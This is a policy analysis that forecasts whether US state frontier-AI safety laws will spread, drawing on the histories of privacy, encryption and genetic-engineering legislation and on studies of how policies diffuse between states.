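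The idea spread much further inside other laws. The consumer privacy laws typically treat biometric data as sensitive, and by 2018 thirteen states included it in their breach laws. Colorado amended its consumer privacy law in 2024 to add duties that Francis traces partly to the Illinois act, but it left enforcement to public officials. A forecaster who counted only stand-alone biometric laws would have seen almost no influence from the Illinois law. Frontier provisions could spread the same way, as Connecticut's whistleblower rule already has.

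The Illinois law went 16 years without a major amendment, until court rulings prompted one. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that people could sue without showing any actual harm. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) it held that a company commits a new violation each time it scans the same employee's fingerprint without consent. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion, and the court suggested that legislators address the problem. In August 2024 Governor Pritzker signed an amendment that limits each person to one recovery, however many scans the company made.

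That kind of correction is less likely for frontier laws because, except in whistleblower cases, they leave enforcement to state officials, so private lawyers cannot use them to build up billions of dollars in claims. The amount a company could owe under the New York or California law depends on how an attorney general counts violations, and no court has yet ruled on how to count them.

### The failed federal privacy bills

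Congress came closest to replacing the state consumer laws in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have given people nationwide rights over their data and overridden most of the five state laws in place at the time. It exempted some state laws, including Illinois's biometric act. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 in July, with two California Democrats voting against it.

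California's governor and privacy agency objected that the bill would replace their law with weaker protections and stop the state from strengthening them later. In September, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, said she shared those concerns. The bill never reached a floor vote. Preemption was one problem, but Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, also thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak.

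Cantwell then negotiated a new bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, with Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee. They released it in April 2024. It too would have overridden most state consumer privacy laws, and California officials again objected. Republican House leaders disliked its provisions letting individuals sue, and civil rights groups withdrew their support after the sponsors removed protections against discrimination. In June the committee canceled a vote on the bill shortly before it was due to begin.

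Preemption probably hurt federal privacy legislation more in 2022 than in 2024. Sponsors could not easily drop it, because relief from differing state laws was the main thing a federal bill offered industry. By the end of June 2024, nineteen states had consumer privacy laws, so a federal law that preempted them would have overridden many more than two years earlier. ITIF argues that the growing number of differing state laws makes a national law more urgent, but so far each new one has also given more state officials a law to defend. Members of Congress introduced another proposal, the SECURE Data Act, in 2026.

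Congress does sometimes override state technology laws. In December 2003 it overrode most state laws on spam email, including a strict Californian law due to take effect two weeks later. A reference class of data breach, consumer privacy and biometric laws omits this case and makes federal overrides look rarer than they are.

### Rates a forecaster can use

The table puts the three histories side by side. Times run from the year in which the first state enacted its law.

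| | Breach notification | Consumer privacy | Biometric privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First law | California, 2002 | California, 2018 | Illinois, 2008 |
| Second adopter | 3 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| Tenth adopter | 3 years | 5 years | None after 18 years |
| Latest or last adopter | 50th after 16 years | 21st after 8 years | 3rd after 9 years |
| Adopters with a weaker text | 30 of 49 (harm exception) | 9 of 20 (no universal opt-out) | 2 of 2 (no private suits) |
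| First major amendment to the first law | 5 years, stricter | 2 years, stricter | 16 years, weaker |
| Federal override | None | None | None |

The five-year figure for breach laws is based on a 2007 amendment that extended California's law to medical information. Different definitions of "major" or "weaker" would give different figures. For example, if "weaker" meant any departure from the first state's law, the figure for consumer privacy laws would be 20 of 20.

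Frontier AI laws have at first spread faster than data breach, consumer privacy or biometric laws did. Two years after the first law in each of those fields, one state had a breach law, one had a consumer privacy law and two had biometric laws. Three states had frontier laws within ten months of the first. Part of that speed reflects parallel work rather than copying, since New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before SB 53 was in its final form.

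How quickly the first states copy a law is a poor guide to how many eventually will. Texas followed Illinois on biometrics within about a year, but the next state didn't act for another eight years. The time to the tenth adopter is more useful, and in two of the three cases it was five years or less. Applied directly to frontier laws, that rate would give a probability of about two in three that a tenth state adopts one by September 2030. Three cases can't support a number that precise, and there are good reasons to think frontier laws differ from privacy laws.

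The privacy record is also a poor guide to which states will act. ITIF lists 21 states with a consumer privacy law. New York and Illinois are not among them, so a 2025 forecast of the next frontier laws based on that list would have missed both. Michigan and Massachusetts, where CSIS found similar frontier bills, are not on the list either.

### Where the analogy is weak

Consumer privacy laws apply to far more companies than the frontier laws, which cover a handful of developers. Alabama's privacy law covers businesses that handle the data of as few as 25,000 consumers, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Alabama Enacts Comprehensive Privacy Law*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California and offer their models in New York and Illinois, so the first three frontier laws already bind them.

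A fourth state has less reason to copy a frontier AI safety law than it had to copy a breach notification law. A breach law protects only the residents of the state that passes it. When ChoicePoint disclosed its data breach in 2005, it at first notified only Californians, because only California required notice. By contrast, a safety framework that Anthropic publishes to comply with California's law is available to everyone, and if it makes a model safer, people in Ohio benefit as much as people in Los Angeles. If Ohio copied SB 53 word for word, it would add another agency to receive incident reports and another attorney general who could impose fines, but little else.

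Companion chatbot laws spread much faster than frontier laws in 2026. Spillover is one possible explanation. Others are that a chatbot law lets a state protect its own children and that chatbots attract more public attention.

Among privacy laws, Florida's 2023 law is the most similar in coverage to a frontier AI law. It applies mainly to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that also sell online advertising, make smart speakers or run large app stores. No other state has copied it, but other states had broader alternatives that also covered the largest companies. They may therefore have rejected Florida's approach without rejecting regulation of those companies.

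Frontier AI laws could also be easier to copy because they cover few companies. Most opposition to privacy bills is about the cost of compliance, which a broad bill imposes on retailers, banks and other local employers in every legislator's district. A frontier bill, unlike Colorado's AI Act, costs these businesses nothing. Developers that already comply in California have little reason to fight an identical law elsewhere, since complying with it would cost them almost nothing extra.

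Companies may help such a text spread. Industry lobbyists promoted the privacy framework they preferred, and it displaced California's. Frontier developers have a similar interest in uniform wording, and New York has already replaced much of its own text with California's. The developers may prefer a federal route, though, as OpenAI's June 2026 proposal suggests.

On balance, the small number of companies probably makes exact copies rarer and variations more common. If copying SB 53 achieves little, a legislator who wants to accomplish something must add to it, as Illinois did with audits. But additions bring back the companies' opposition, which would make a bill less likely to pass. States that copied privacy laws most often dropped the provision companies feared most, the right of individuals to sue. The equivalent in frontier bills is the outside audit. If the next state to act keeps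 Illinois's audit requirement, it will depart from that pattern.

Party control is another difference. Privacy laws spread to Republican-led states fairly quickly. Utah became the fourth state with a consumer privacy law in 2022, and Texas, Tennessee, Oklahoma and Alabama have followed. All three frontier laws came from states under Democratic control. Without Republican-led states there are far fewer potential adopters, so the first frontier law in one of them would be strong evidence that these laws are spreading as privacy laws did.

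The breach laws also suggest that a single public incident can matter more than any of these structural features. No state copied California's law in the two years before ChoicePoint disclosed its breach, but 33 states acted within two years of the disclosure. California's law had helped bring the breach to light. Frontier laws are less likely to create such publicity, because companies send their incident reports to state agencies instead of to the people affected, and California exempts those reports from its public records law.

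The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 became public, but most state legislatures had already finished their regular sessions. Their 2027 sessions will be the first chance to see whether it has an effect like ChoicePoint's. If several dozen frontier bills appear by the end of March 2027, compared with the handful introduced in 2026, the breach-law history would deserve more weight in forecasts. If the number stays in single digits, the biometric laws would be the better comparison.

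## Historical comparison: encryption and genetic engineering

Encryption and genetic engineering are much less favorable comparisons for a new kind of state law than privacy, where dozens of states eventually acted. Legislators have proposed safety and security rules in both fields for decades, and most of the bills failed. Congress enacted none of the 16 measures on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) that its members introduced in 1977 and 1978. It has never required technology companies in general to be able to decrypt their customers' data for the police. When Vermont required labels on genetically engineered food, Congress overrode the law four weeks after it took effect.

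### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects businesses and consumers from thieves and spies, but police and intelligence agencies have long complained that it also protects criminals.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the government had designed to encrypt phone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold part of the key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the parts and listen in. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the government adopted the chip for its own sensitive calls and hoped that industry would follow. Companies refused, mainly because government agencies would hold the keys. In May 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the system, and by July the administration had agreed to work on a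 voluntary alternative.

Congress did pass one related law that year, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone carriers to build networks that the police can tap. If a carrier encrypts a call itself, it must also supply the unscrambled version. It has no such duty when the customer encrypts the call, which was the hardest case for police.

The administration then relied on export controls, which it could set without Congress. Companies could sell encryption of any strength within the United States, but they generally could not export the stronger kinds. Few wanted to make a separate, weaker version for export, so the rules also limited the encryption Americans could buy.

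Most of the resulting bills in Congress aimed to loosen these controls. The Congressional Research Service describes seven encryption bills in the Congress of 1997–98 and seven in the next one. Only one, on federal computer security, passed either chamber, and none became law. The SAFE Act of 1999 had the most support, with 257 co-sponsors in a House of 435 members. Five committees approved five versions, some of them contradictory, and the bill never reached the floor.

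Only three of the 14 failed bills leaned toward government access: one encouraged companies to deposit spare keys with approved agents, one strengthened the president's control over exports, and one offered tax incentives for products with spare keys. Most of the others would have helped the industry or had little to do with access. Congress also failed to deregulate encryption, even when a majority of the House had signed on to doing so. AI companies that want Congress to override state laws face the same difficulty.

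In September 1999 the administration announced that it would drop most of the export limits, and the new rules followed in January 2000. Privacy groups still wanted a statute, because a later administration could reverse the policy, but the computer industry was satisfied and the pressure for a law faded.

### The phone bills of 2016

The dispute returned after December 2015, when attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI could not open an iPhone that one of them had used. A judge ordered Apple to write software to help, but Apple refused.

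Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, released a draft encryption bill in April 2016. Lawfare reported that they called it the Compliance with Court Orders Act and asked for public comment before introducing it. They never introduced it. By late May the effort was dead, according to Reuters' *Here's Where The Push for Encryption Law Is* (2016), although Burr had repeatedly said legislation was imminent.

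Technology companies and civil liberties groups opposed the idea, as they had in the 1990s, but Reuters also found deep divisions within the government. The Justice Department wanted access, while White House technology advisers and the Commerce and State departments did not. Officials at the CIA and the National Security Agency worried that a law would interfere with their own encryption work. Senator Lindsey Graham, at first a supporter, changed his mind after intelligence officials briefed him. Some supporters feared that a failed bill would strengthen Apple in court. Meanwhile, the FBI had found another way into the phone and conceded privately that the phone held nothing of value.

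The momentum from a deadly attack lasted less than six months. If the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 follows the same course, its effect will be fading when most state legislatures begin their 2027 sessions. But one case is weak evidence, and the breach laws of 2005 and 2006 show that the effect can last much longer.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1681* (2016) summarizes the arguments over a California bill that would have fined phone and operating system makers $2,500 for each phone they could not decrypt under a court order. The Manhattan district attorney had reported that Apple's encryption prevented investigators from carrying out 111 search warrants in about a year. Opponents replied that any back door built for the police would also be open to criminals and foreign governments. They could also point to the FBI's 1992 warning that most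 wiretaps would be unintelligible within three years, which proved wrong.

The analysis also found that the draft set no deadline for decrypting a phone and that criminals could evade it by installing their own encryption software. The bill died in April 2016. Threatpost's *California Kills Phone Decryption Bill, But Bigger Battles Loom* describes similar bills in New York and Louisiana, which also failed. A bill in Congress to prohibit states from passing such laws failed too.

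Two years earlier, however, California had required smartphones to include a "kill switch" that makes a stolen phone unusable. Many manufacturers had already added the feature at the request of the police, and it served their customers. The decryption bill, by contrast, would have made companies remove a protection they advertised. The frontier laws that have passed more closely resemble the 2014 kill-switch law, since most large developers had already published safety frameworks.

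### Child-safety bills

Newer federal bills would use the threat of lawsuits instead of direct orders. The EARN IT Act would make it easier to sue online services over child sexual abuse material that their users share. EFF, the digital rights group, argues that companies would protect themselves by abandoning end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company carrying a message from reading it.

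Senators introduced the EARN IT Act in 2020, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 text was almost the same as the 2022 text (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2023). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill every time, but the full Senate never voted on it, and the last version expired in January 2025 (BillTrack50, *EARN IT Act of 2023*). Reintroducing the bill without fixing the main objection worked badly, as it did for California's driverless-truck bill.

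The STOP CSAM Act has a similar purpose. According to CyberScoop, the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in 2023, but Senator Ron Wyden then blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop.

That bill may still become law as part of a larger defense bill. *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026) reports that a proposed package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill includes it, while the House's version lacks the part that would allow lawsuits. As of December 5, 2026, negotiators had not published a final text. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, expected a vote within days. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so a provision inside it does not need its own floor time and is much harder for one senator to stop.

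### Australia's different result

Australia's Parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act in December 2018, eleven weeks after the government introduced it. The act lets police and intelligence agencies order a company to build new ways to help them access data, but not to create a "systemic weakness" in its products. Technology companies and security experts made much the same objections that Americans had made since 1993.

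The main difference was political. In Australia the government wanted the law, and the opposition Labor Party had misgivings but voted for it on the last sitting day of the year, on the understanding that Parliament would consider amendments later. In the United States the executive branch was split, and any of several committees or a single senator could block a bill. The American failures may therefore have as much to do with Congress as with encryption, so they may be a poor guide to what will happen in a state legislature, or in a country where one party can pass laws on its own.

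### Counting the encryption bills

Ten American bills since 1997 would have widened government access to encrypted data or pushed companies in that direction, and none became law. They are the three federal bills from the 1990s, the three state phone bills, the three versions of EARN IT and the 2023 STOP CSAM Act. The table shows how the count changes with the doubtful cases.

| How the cases are counted | Enacted | Share |
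|---|---|---|
| Ten bills | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| EARN IT counted once | 0 of 8 | 0% |
| Clipper chip and Burr-Feinstein draft added, though neither was a bill | 0 of 12 | 0% |
| CALEA added to the ten | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| CALEA added, and STOP CSAM passes in the defense bill | 2 of 12 | 17% |

The next bill could still become law despite the record of 0 in 10. If each bill had the same probability *p* of becoming law, and the results were independent, all ten would fail with probability (1 − *p*)^10. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%, so any lower rate is reasonably consistent with the record.

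The count also can't show that encryption bills do worse than others. Seven of the ten were federal, and only about 3.7% of ordinary federal bills become law in Nay's data, so seven ordinary bills would all fail about 77% of the time. A better sign of unusual resistance is that Senate committees approved five of these seven bills, but none received a floor vote.

### Recombinant DNA and the guidelines that replaced a law

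In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms and put the result into living bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new epidemic disease. In 1973 a group of scientists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and in February 1975 more than 140 researchers endorsed the pause at a conference at Asilomar, California. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, issued safety guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that ignored the guidelines risked losing their grants.

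Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the scientists were making public policy in private. His bill to create a national commission passed the Senate in May 1976 and died in the House, according to *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017). Other members of Congress then proposed licenses, inspections and fines. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills from 1976 to 1979, all unsuccessful.

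Many people at the time expected a federal law. In 1977 Time's *Doomsday* wrote of "impending federal legislation". Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, also described a bill on its way to enactment, but he noted that some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm now thought the research was safe. They lobbied against the strictest provisions. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 delegates to a scientific conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's new bill. No federal law passed, so a forecaster who gave one a 90% chance in early 1977 would have received a Brier score of 0.81.

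The 1977 bills never became law, although nobody seriously disputed what the safety standards should be. Most of the bills would have extended the NIH guidelines to every laboratory, including private ones. Members of Congress disagreed over how to administer the rules and whether federal law should override stricter local ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes a House bill with a strong override clause and a Senate bill that lacked one because Kennedy defended local governments' right to set stricter rules.

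The need for a law also seemed to shrink. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) found that most companies had chosen to follow the guidelines voluntarily, while according to the National Library of Medicine's history, federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. By both accounts, few laboratories were outside the system. In 1978 scientists used recombinant DNA to make human insulin, an obvious medical benefit. NIH relaxed its rules in January 1979 after experiments with a common gut bacterium had caused no harm.

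#### Cities and states acted first

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory". Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology paused their riskier experiments while a panel of eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that let the work resume under standards that Time called only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines.

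Spivak and colleagues name five other municipalities that passed rules and one, Ann Arbor, that considered rules but did not pass them. Maryland and New York enacted state laws, while California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Wisconsin debated similar measures but passed none. In total, six of seven municipalities and two of seven states passed rules, but none of the federal bills passed. The local rates are probably too high, because histories rarely record places where a proposal failed early. Still, a subject's failure in Congress was a poor predictor of its chances in states and municipalities.

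### The yearly ban on edited embryos

Human cloning followed a similar path in Congress. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, members introduced ten stand-alone cloning bills within two years, and none became law. The House passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not act.

Budget riders have done better. A rider is a provision attached to a bill on another subject, often a spending bill that Congress must pass to keep agencies open. Spivak and colleagues found that Congress passed 22 stem-cell measures from 1998 to 2015, 15 of them as provisions in spending bills.

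In December 2015 Congress passed a rider that forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to spend money considering applications for research that makes heritable genetic changes to human embryos. Researchers cannot lawfully start such a trial without the FDA, so the rider in effect bans these trials. Legislators wrote it without holding public hearings on a permanent law, and it lapses unless Congress renews it.

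Congress has renewed the ban every year. It came closest to lapsing in 2019, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). A House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill in May, and the full committee restored it by voice vote in June. Sanford Bishop, the Democrat who had removed it, accepted it as a safeguard until the responsible committees could write a proper policy, which they still have not done. Lifting the ban was politically risky at the time because a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies the previous November.

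*Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House passed its fiscal 2027 spending bill with the rider in place. Industry is now pressing to reopen the question. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a startup that hopes to prove that the benefits of editing out disease-causing genes outweigh the risks.

In 2017 Spivak and colleagues warned that such riders were "sticky" and that this one might be here to stay, and so far they have been right. A common rule of thumb for estimating the odds from an unbroken record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. That turns ten renewals in ten years into 11 in 12, or about a 92% chance of another. A one-year federal rule on frontier AI in a spending or defense bill could also last far longer than its expiry date suggests.

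### Two labeling laws

California passed a law on home gene-editing kits in 2019. Anyone who sells a kit in the state must warn buyers, on the website and on the package, that it is not for use on themselves. Like SB 53, the law applies to few sellers and relies on disclosure, but unlike SB 53 it costs them almost nothing.

Vermont's law on genetically engineered food was far more ambitious. It required manufacturers and retailers to label such food from July 1, 2016, and barred them from advertising it as "natural". Food companies sued and asked a federal court to suspend the law. In April 2015 the judge refused but let some of the companies' free-speech claims proceed, according to Covington's *Court Allows Vermont's GMO Labeling Law to Go into Effect* (2015).

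The industry also argued to Congress against what Gerrard (2016), in *Vermont will not enforce GMO labeling law*, calls a patchwork of state rules. The House passed a bill in 2015 that would have overridden state laws and left labeling voluntary, but that approach stalled in the Senate. A new version that made disclosure mandatory passed the Senate 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117, according to Arnold & Porter's *Vermont GMO Labeling Law Preempted, Only Two Weeks After Going Into Effect* (2016). President Obama signed it on July 29, and Vermont's attorney general stopped enforcing the state law on August 2.

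The federal law was weaker. World Grain's *U.S. president signs GMO labeling bill into law* reports that companies could use text, a symbol or just a link to a website. States could no longer require anything "not identical" to the federal disclosure, according to The National Law Review's *President Obama Signs S. 764 Law Preempting Vermont GE Labeling Law*. Greenberg Traurig's *President Obama Signs GMO Labeling Bill into Law* says the federal law also ended laws in Alaska, Connecticut and Maine that had not taken effect. Federal labels did not become compulsory until 2022, so for more than five years no government in the country enforced a general labeling rule.

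Vermont's law still had some effect. Many companies had already changed their packages to comply, and some kept the labels. Developers might similarly keep publishing safety frameworks if Congress removed the requirement.

Congress put the override into a bill on the National Sea Grant College Program, which funds ocean and coastal research, so a search by title would have missed it. U.S. Congress' *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016) still begins with that program's name. Questions about whether federal law will displace AI laws should therefore cover any act of Congress, whatever its title.

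### Counting the genetic engineering laws

All the federal measures on recombinant DNA failed, though the count varies by source. Spivak and colleagues give 14 bills in their text and 16 measures, including one resolution, in their table. Kennedy's 1975 bill brings the total to 17.

Adding the ten cloning bills gives 0 of 27. Adding the embryo rider and the food-labeling law as well gives 2 of 29, or 7%, but that rate is too high because the denominator omits the food-labeling bills that failed.

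Counting subjects instead of bills changes the figure much more. Congress has considered rules for recombinant DNA research, human cloning, embryo editing and food labels, and it imposed a binding national rule on two of the four. The same history therefore gives 7% for whether a particular bill will become law and 50% for whether Congress will ever legislate on the subject. The 50% rests on only four cases, which I chose because they were prominent.

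### How well each field fits frontier AI

Encryption is the best comparison for bills that would force developers to change what they build. Like encryption bills, these proposals affect a few large companies that sell one product nationwide, and technical experts can argue that the required feature is itself dangerous. O'Grady (2026) argues in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* that the mandatory shutoff mechanisms for AI agents in the House bill that followed the July intrusion would threaten critical infrastructure. The comparison is imperfect because a shutoff mechanism does not let the government read anyone's messages. But release bans and shutdown requirements have already failed in California and New York, as the encryption record would suggest.

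The encryption comparison fits requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents much less well. Those requirements don't make a product worse for its users, so they have not united companies, security experts and civil liberties groups in opposition. Three states have enacted them, while none of the three phone-decryption bills became law. A forecaster who applied the encryption record to every frontier bill would have wrongly expected SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 to fail.

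Recombinant DNA also resembles frontier AI in that researchers raised the alarm themselves, the feared disaster was hypothetical, and voluntary standards came before legislation. In both cases, Congress has had nearly the same dispute over whether to override stricter local rules. The White House's demand that developers hire outside auditors could persuade members that a statute can wait, as the NIH guidelines did.

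The main reason to doubt the comparison is that fears about recombinant DNA faded as experiments went on without harm, whereas AI incidents have become more serious, and the July intrusion led to new bills. NIH could also discipline laboratories by withholding grants, but frontier developers do not depend on such grants. And in the 1970s guidelines took the place of a law, while three states have already turned voluntary AI frameworks into legal duties. The recombinant DNA record deserves significant weight in forecasts of a stand-alone federal frontier law, but little in forecasts of whether another state will act.

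Vermont's labeling law for genetically engineered food is the most worrying precedent for supporters of the state AI laws. It was the first disclosure rule of its kind in the nation, and Congress displaced it 28 days after it took effect, at the request of companies that wanted one national standard. California's frontier law, by contrast, has been in force for eleven months. The cost of complying explains part of the difference. A food company had to print special packages for Vermont or relabel its products everywhere, while one published framework largely satisfies both California and New York. The precedent will fit better in 2028, when Illinois begins to require independent audits, which the California and New York laws do not.

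## Studies of copying: how laws spread between states

Privacy, encryption and genetic engineering are only a few cases, and a forecaster could easily have picked others. Political scientists have reduced this selection problem by measuring how hundreds of laws spread between states, which they call policy diffusion. Most of their studies estimate the chance that a state without a given law will adopt it in a particular year. They call this chance the hazard rate and estimate it with event-history analysis.

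### The yearly chance of adoption

Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, applied the method to state lotteries. New Hampshire started the first one in 1964, and 27 states had followed its lead or begun with it by 1986. The data contain one entry per state per year, scored 1 if the state adopted a lottery that year and 0 if it did not. Illinois, which adopted in 1974, has ten zeros and then a one. After that it leaves the "risk set", the group of states that could still adopt. The model is:

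*P*(*i*, *t*) = Φ(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *P*(*i*, *t*) is the probability that state *i* adopts in year *t*, given that it has not adopted before. The *x* terms are facts about the state that year, such as its income or the number of its neighbors that already have a lottery. The *b* terms are weights estimated from the data, and *a* is a constant. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which is S-shaped and turns any number into a probability. Many later studies use the similar logistic curve, for which the same sum equals the logarithm of the odds, ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)].

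In the lottery study, each neighboring state with a lottery adds 0.25 to the sum. A state with average income, an average share of religious fundamentalists, poor public finances, an election for governor that year and two such neighbors has a sum of about −1.52, which means a 6.3% chance of adopting one. With six such neighbors, the sum is −0.52 and the chance is 30%.

Neighbors mattered less when other conditions were unfavorable. In the year after an election, with average finances, going from two neighbors to six raised the chance only from 0.6% to 6.5%. Berry and Berry read this as support for their theory that outside examples help most where politicians already want to act, but their equation has no term for such an interaction. On an S-shaped curve, any factor changes a low probability more the closer that probability is to 50%, so the pattern comes at least partly from the choice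 of curve.

Neighboring states mattered in the spread of lotteries because people could cross the state line and spend their money on another state's tickets. Frontier AI laws create no such pressure, and the three states that have enacted them do not border one another.

### Four reasons to copy

States can adopt the same law for different reasons. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied three kinds of antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and found evidence of four mechanisms:

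- Learning: a government adopts a rule because it seems to have worked elsewhere. This explains little of the spread of frontier laws so far. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California had enacted anything, and Illinois legislators voted when California's law had been in force for less than five months.
- Competition: a government worries about losing business to other places. In frontier AI this favors lighter laws. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the governors of California and New York worried that an overly strict law would cost their states AI business.
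- Imitation: a smaller place copies a larger one. New York's switch to much of California's text may have been imitation, though companies were also asking for it.
- Coercion: a higher level of government forces the choice. The federal government has so far pushed states away from AI laws. Illinois, in turn, forbids its cities to regulate frontier models, so Chicago cannot pass a stricter rule.

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* studied how smoking rules spread between cities and found that imitation faded sooner than the other three mechanisms. If imitation is the main force behind the frontier bills, most copies should come early. But smoking rules differ greatly from AI law, and one study of them can't establish how long imitation would last for AI bills.

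### What hundreds of laws show

The State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database lists the year in which each state adopted each of more than 700 policies. On average, 24 states adopted each policy, according to R Documentation's *policies*, a manual page for the data. That average would be a poor starting estimate of how many states will copy a frontier AI law, because about a third of the policies were written to be copied. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for every state to adopt, supplied 187 of them, and another 52 are agreements between states.

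DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, combined most of this database with laws that economists had studied, for 602 policies in total from the 1950s to 2020. Their model gives each state a score between −1 and 1 for each kind of similarity. The score is high if the states that have already adopted a law are concentrated among those most like the state in question, and near zero if they are spread randomly. The logistic version of the formula estimates how strongly each score predicts adoption.

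Geography mattered about equally throughout, with a weight of 0.36 in the 1970s and 0.42 in the 2010s. Party control was an inconsistent predictor until the 1990s, but by the 2010s it was the strongest, with a weight of 0.64 for states where one party held the governorship and both chambers. Laws also spread faster, with the average yearly chance of adoption rising from 3% to 5%.

That acceleration came from laws that reached 11 to 20 states within ten years. The share that reached more than 20 did not change, and DellaVigna and Kim think laws usually need support from both parties to spread that far.

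The model gives a rough estimate of how much party control should matter for frontier laws. During the 2026 sessions, Democrats fully controlled 15 of the 48 contiguous states, including all three adopters. The party score is about 0.98 for another Democratic-controlled state and about −0.86 for a Republican-controlled one. Since the score has a weight of 0.64, the odds of adoption are about three times as high in the Democratic-controlled state, all else equal.

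DellaVigna and Kim also simulated how a hypothetical law would spread from California. With weights from the 1990s, it spread mainly through the West. With weights from the 2010s, nearby Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it, and it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, a pattern that New York fits.

DellaVigna and Kim stress that these results are correlations. The 5% rate is too high for a new law because their estimates exclude every policy that ended with fewer than five adopters, and frontier laws have only three.

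### Finding copied text by computer

Databases like this one record whether a state adopted a policy but not what its law contains, so they would show California and Illinois as identical adopters. They also ignore repeals, so New York's replacement of the RAISE Act would not appear in them.

Software that compares bill texts can fill part of this gap. A common method is local alignment, which biologists developed to compare DNA. The program adds points for each matching word, subtracts points for each word it skips or changes, and reports the stretch of text with the highest score.

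California and Illinois differ slightly in how they word the death and property damage thresholds in their definitions of "catastrophic risk". California writes "one billion dollars" before the figure $1,000,000,000, and Illinois gives only the figure. If each matching word adds one point and each skipped word subtracts one, the 25 matching words and three skipped ones score 22, whereas an ordinary search for the exact sentence would have found nothing.

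Local alignment, which measures shared wording, has two weaknesses for studying AI bills. Two states' bills may match because both used a third party's draft. The method also misses ideas that a legislature takes from another state and rewrites. For example, it might find no match for Connecticut's whistleblower rule even if the idea came from California.

### The frontier bills of 2025 and 2026

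Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, describe a "Sacramento effect", in which other states follow California's lead. They name six states with new bills on catastrophic risk: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* adds Connecticut, Vermont and Virginia, but it covers any bill with rules specific to foundation or general-purpose models, not only those on catastrophic risk.

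| State and bill | Compared with California's law | Outcome by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Rewritten after signing to match most of it | Law |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same core, plus yearly audits | Law |
| Illinois, SB 3312 | Similar core | Returned to committee in May |
| Illinois, SB 3261 | Adds child-protection plans and audits | In committee since February |
| Massachusetts, S 2630 | Reproduces the text | Pending |
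| Michigan, HB 4668 | Closer to New York's original bill, with audits | Not enacted |
| Nebraska, LB 1083 | Adds child-protection plans | Not enacted |
| Tennessee, HB 1898 | Adds child-protection plans | Not enacted |
| Utah, HB 286 | Adds child-protection plans | Not enacted |
| Vermont, HB 341 | Also covers automated decisions | Not enacted |
| Virginia, HB 713 / SB 365 | One kind of duty, against three in California | Not enacted |
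| Connecticut, SB 5 | Whistleblower protection only | Law |

Only the Massachusetts bill is close to a straight copy. Most sponsors added something, often a requirement for outside audits or a plan to protect children.

Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah are all Republican-led, and the sponsor of the Michigan bill, Sarah Lightner, is also a Republican (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Republican legislators are therefore willing to propose frontier rules, but none of their bills has become law. The party-control result might have led a forecaster to doubt that they would propose any. Lehane told Politico that laws in Republican states might put more weight on children's safety, and the 2026 bills fit that description. Companion chatbot laws show that children's safety can win support from both parties. By July, Babwah Brennen had counted new ones in six states under full Democratic control and eight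 under full Republican control.

The IAPP list also shows that counting by bill number can be unreliable. In early March it had 13 pending entries in ten states, including four in Illinois. None of those four became law, but another Illinois bill, SB 315, did. It was not on the list because it was then still a bill about lending.

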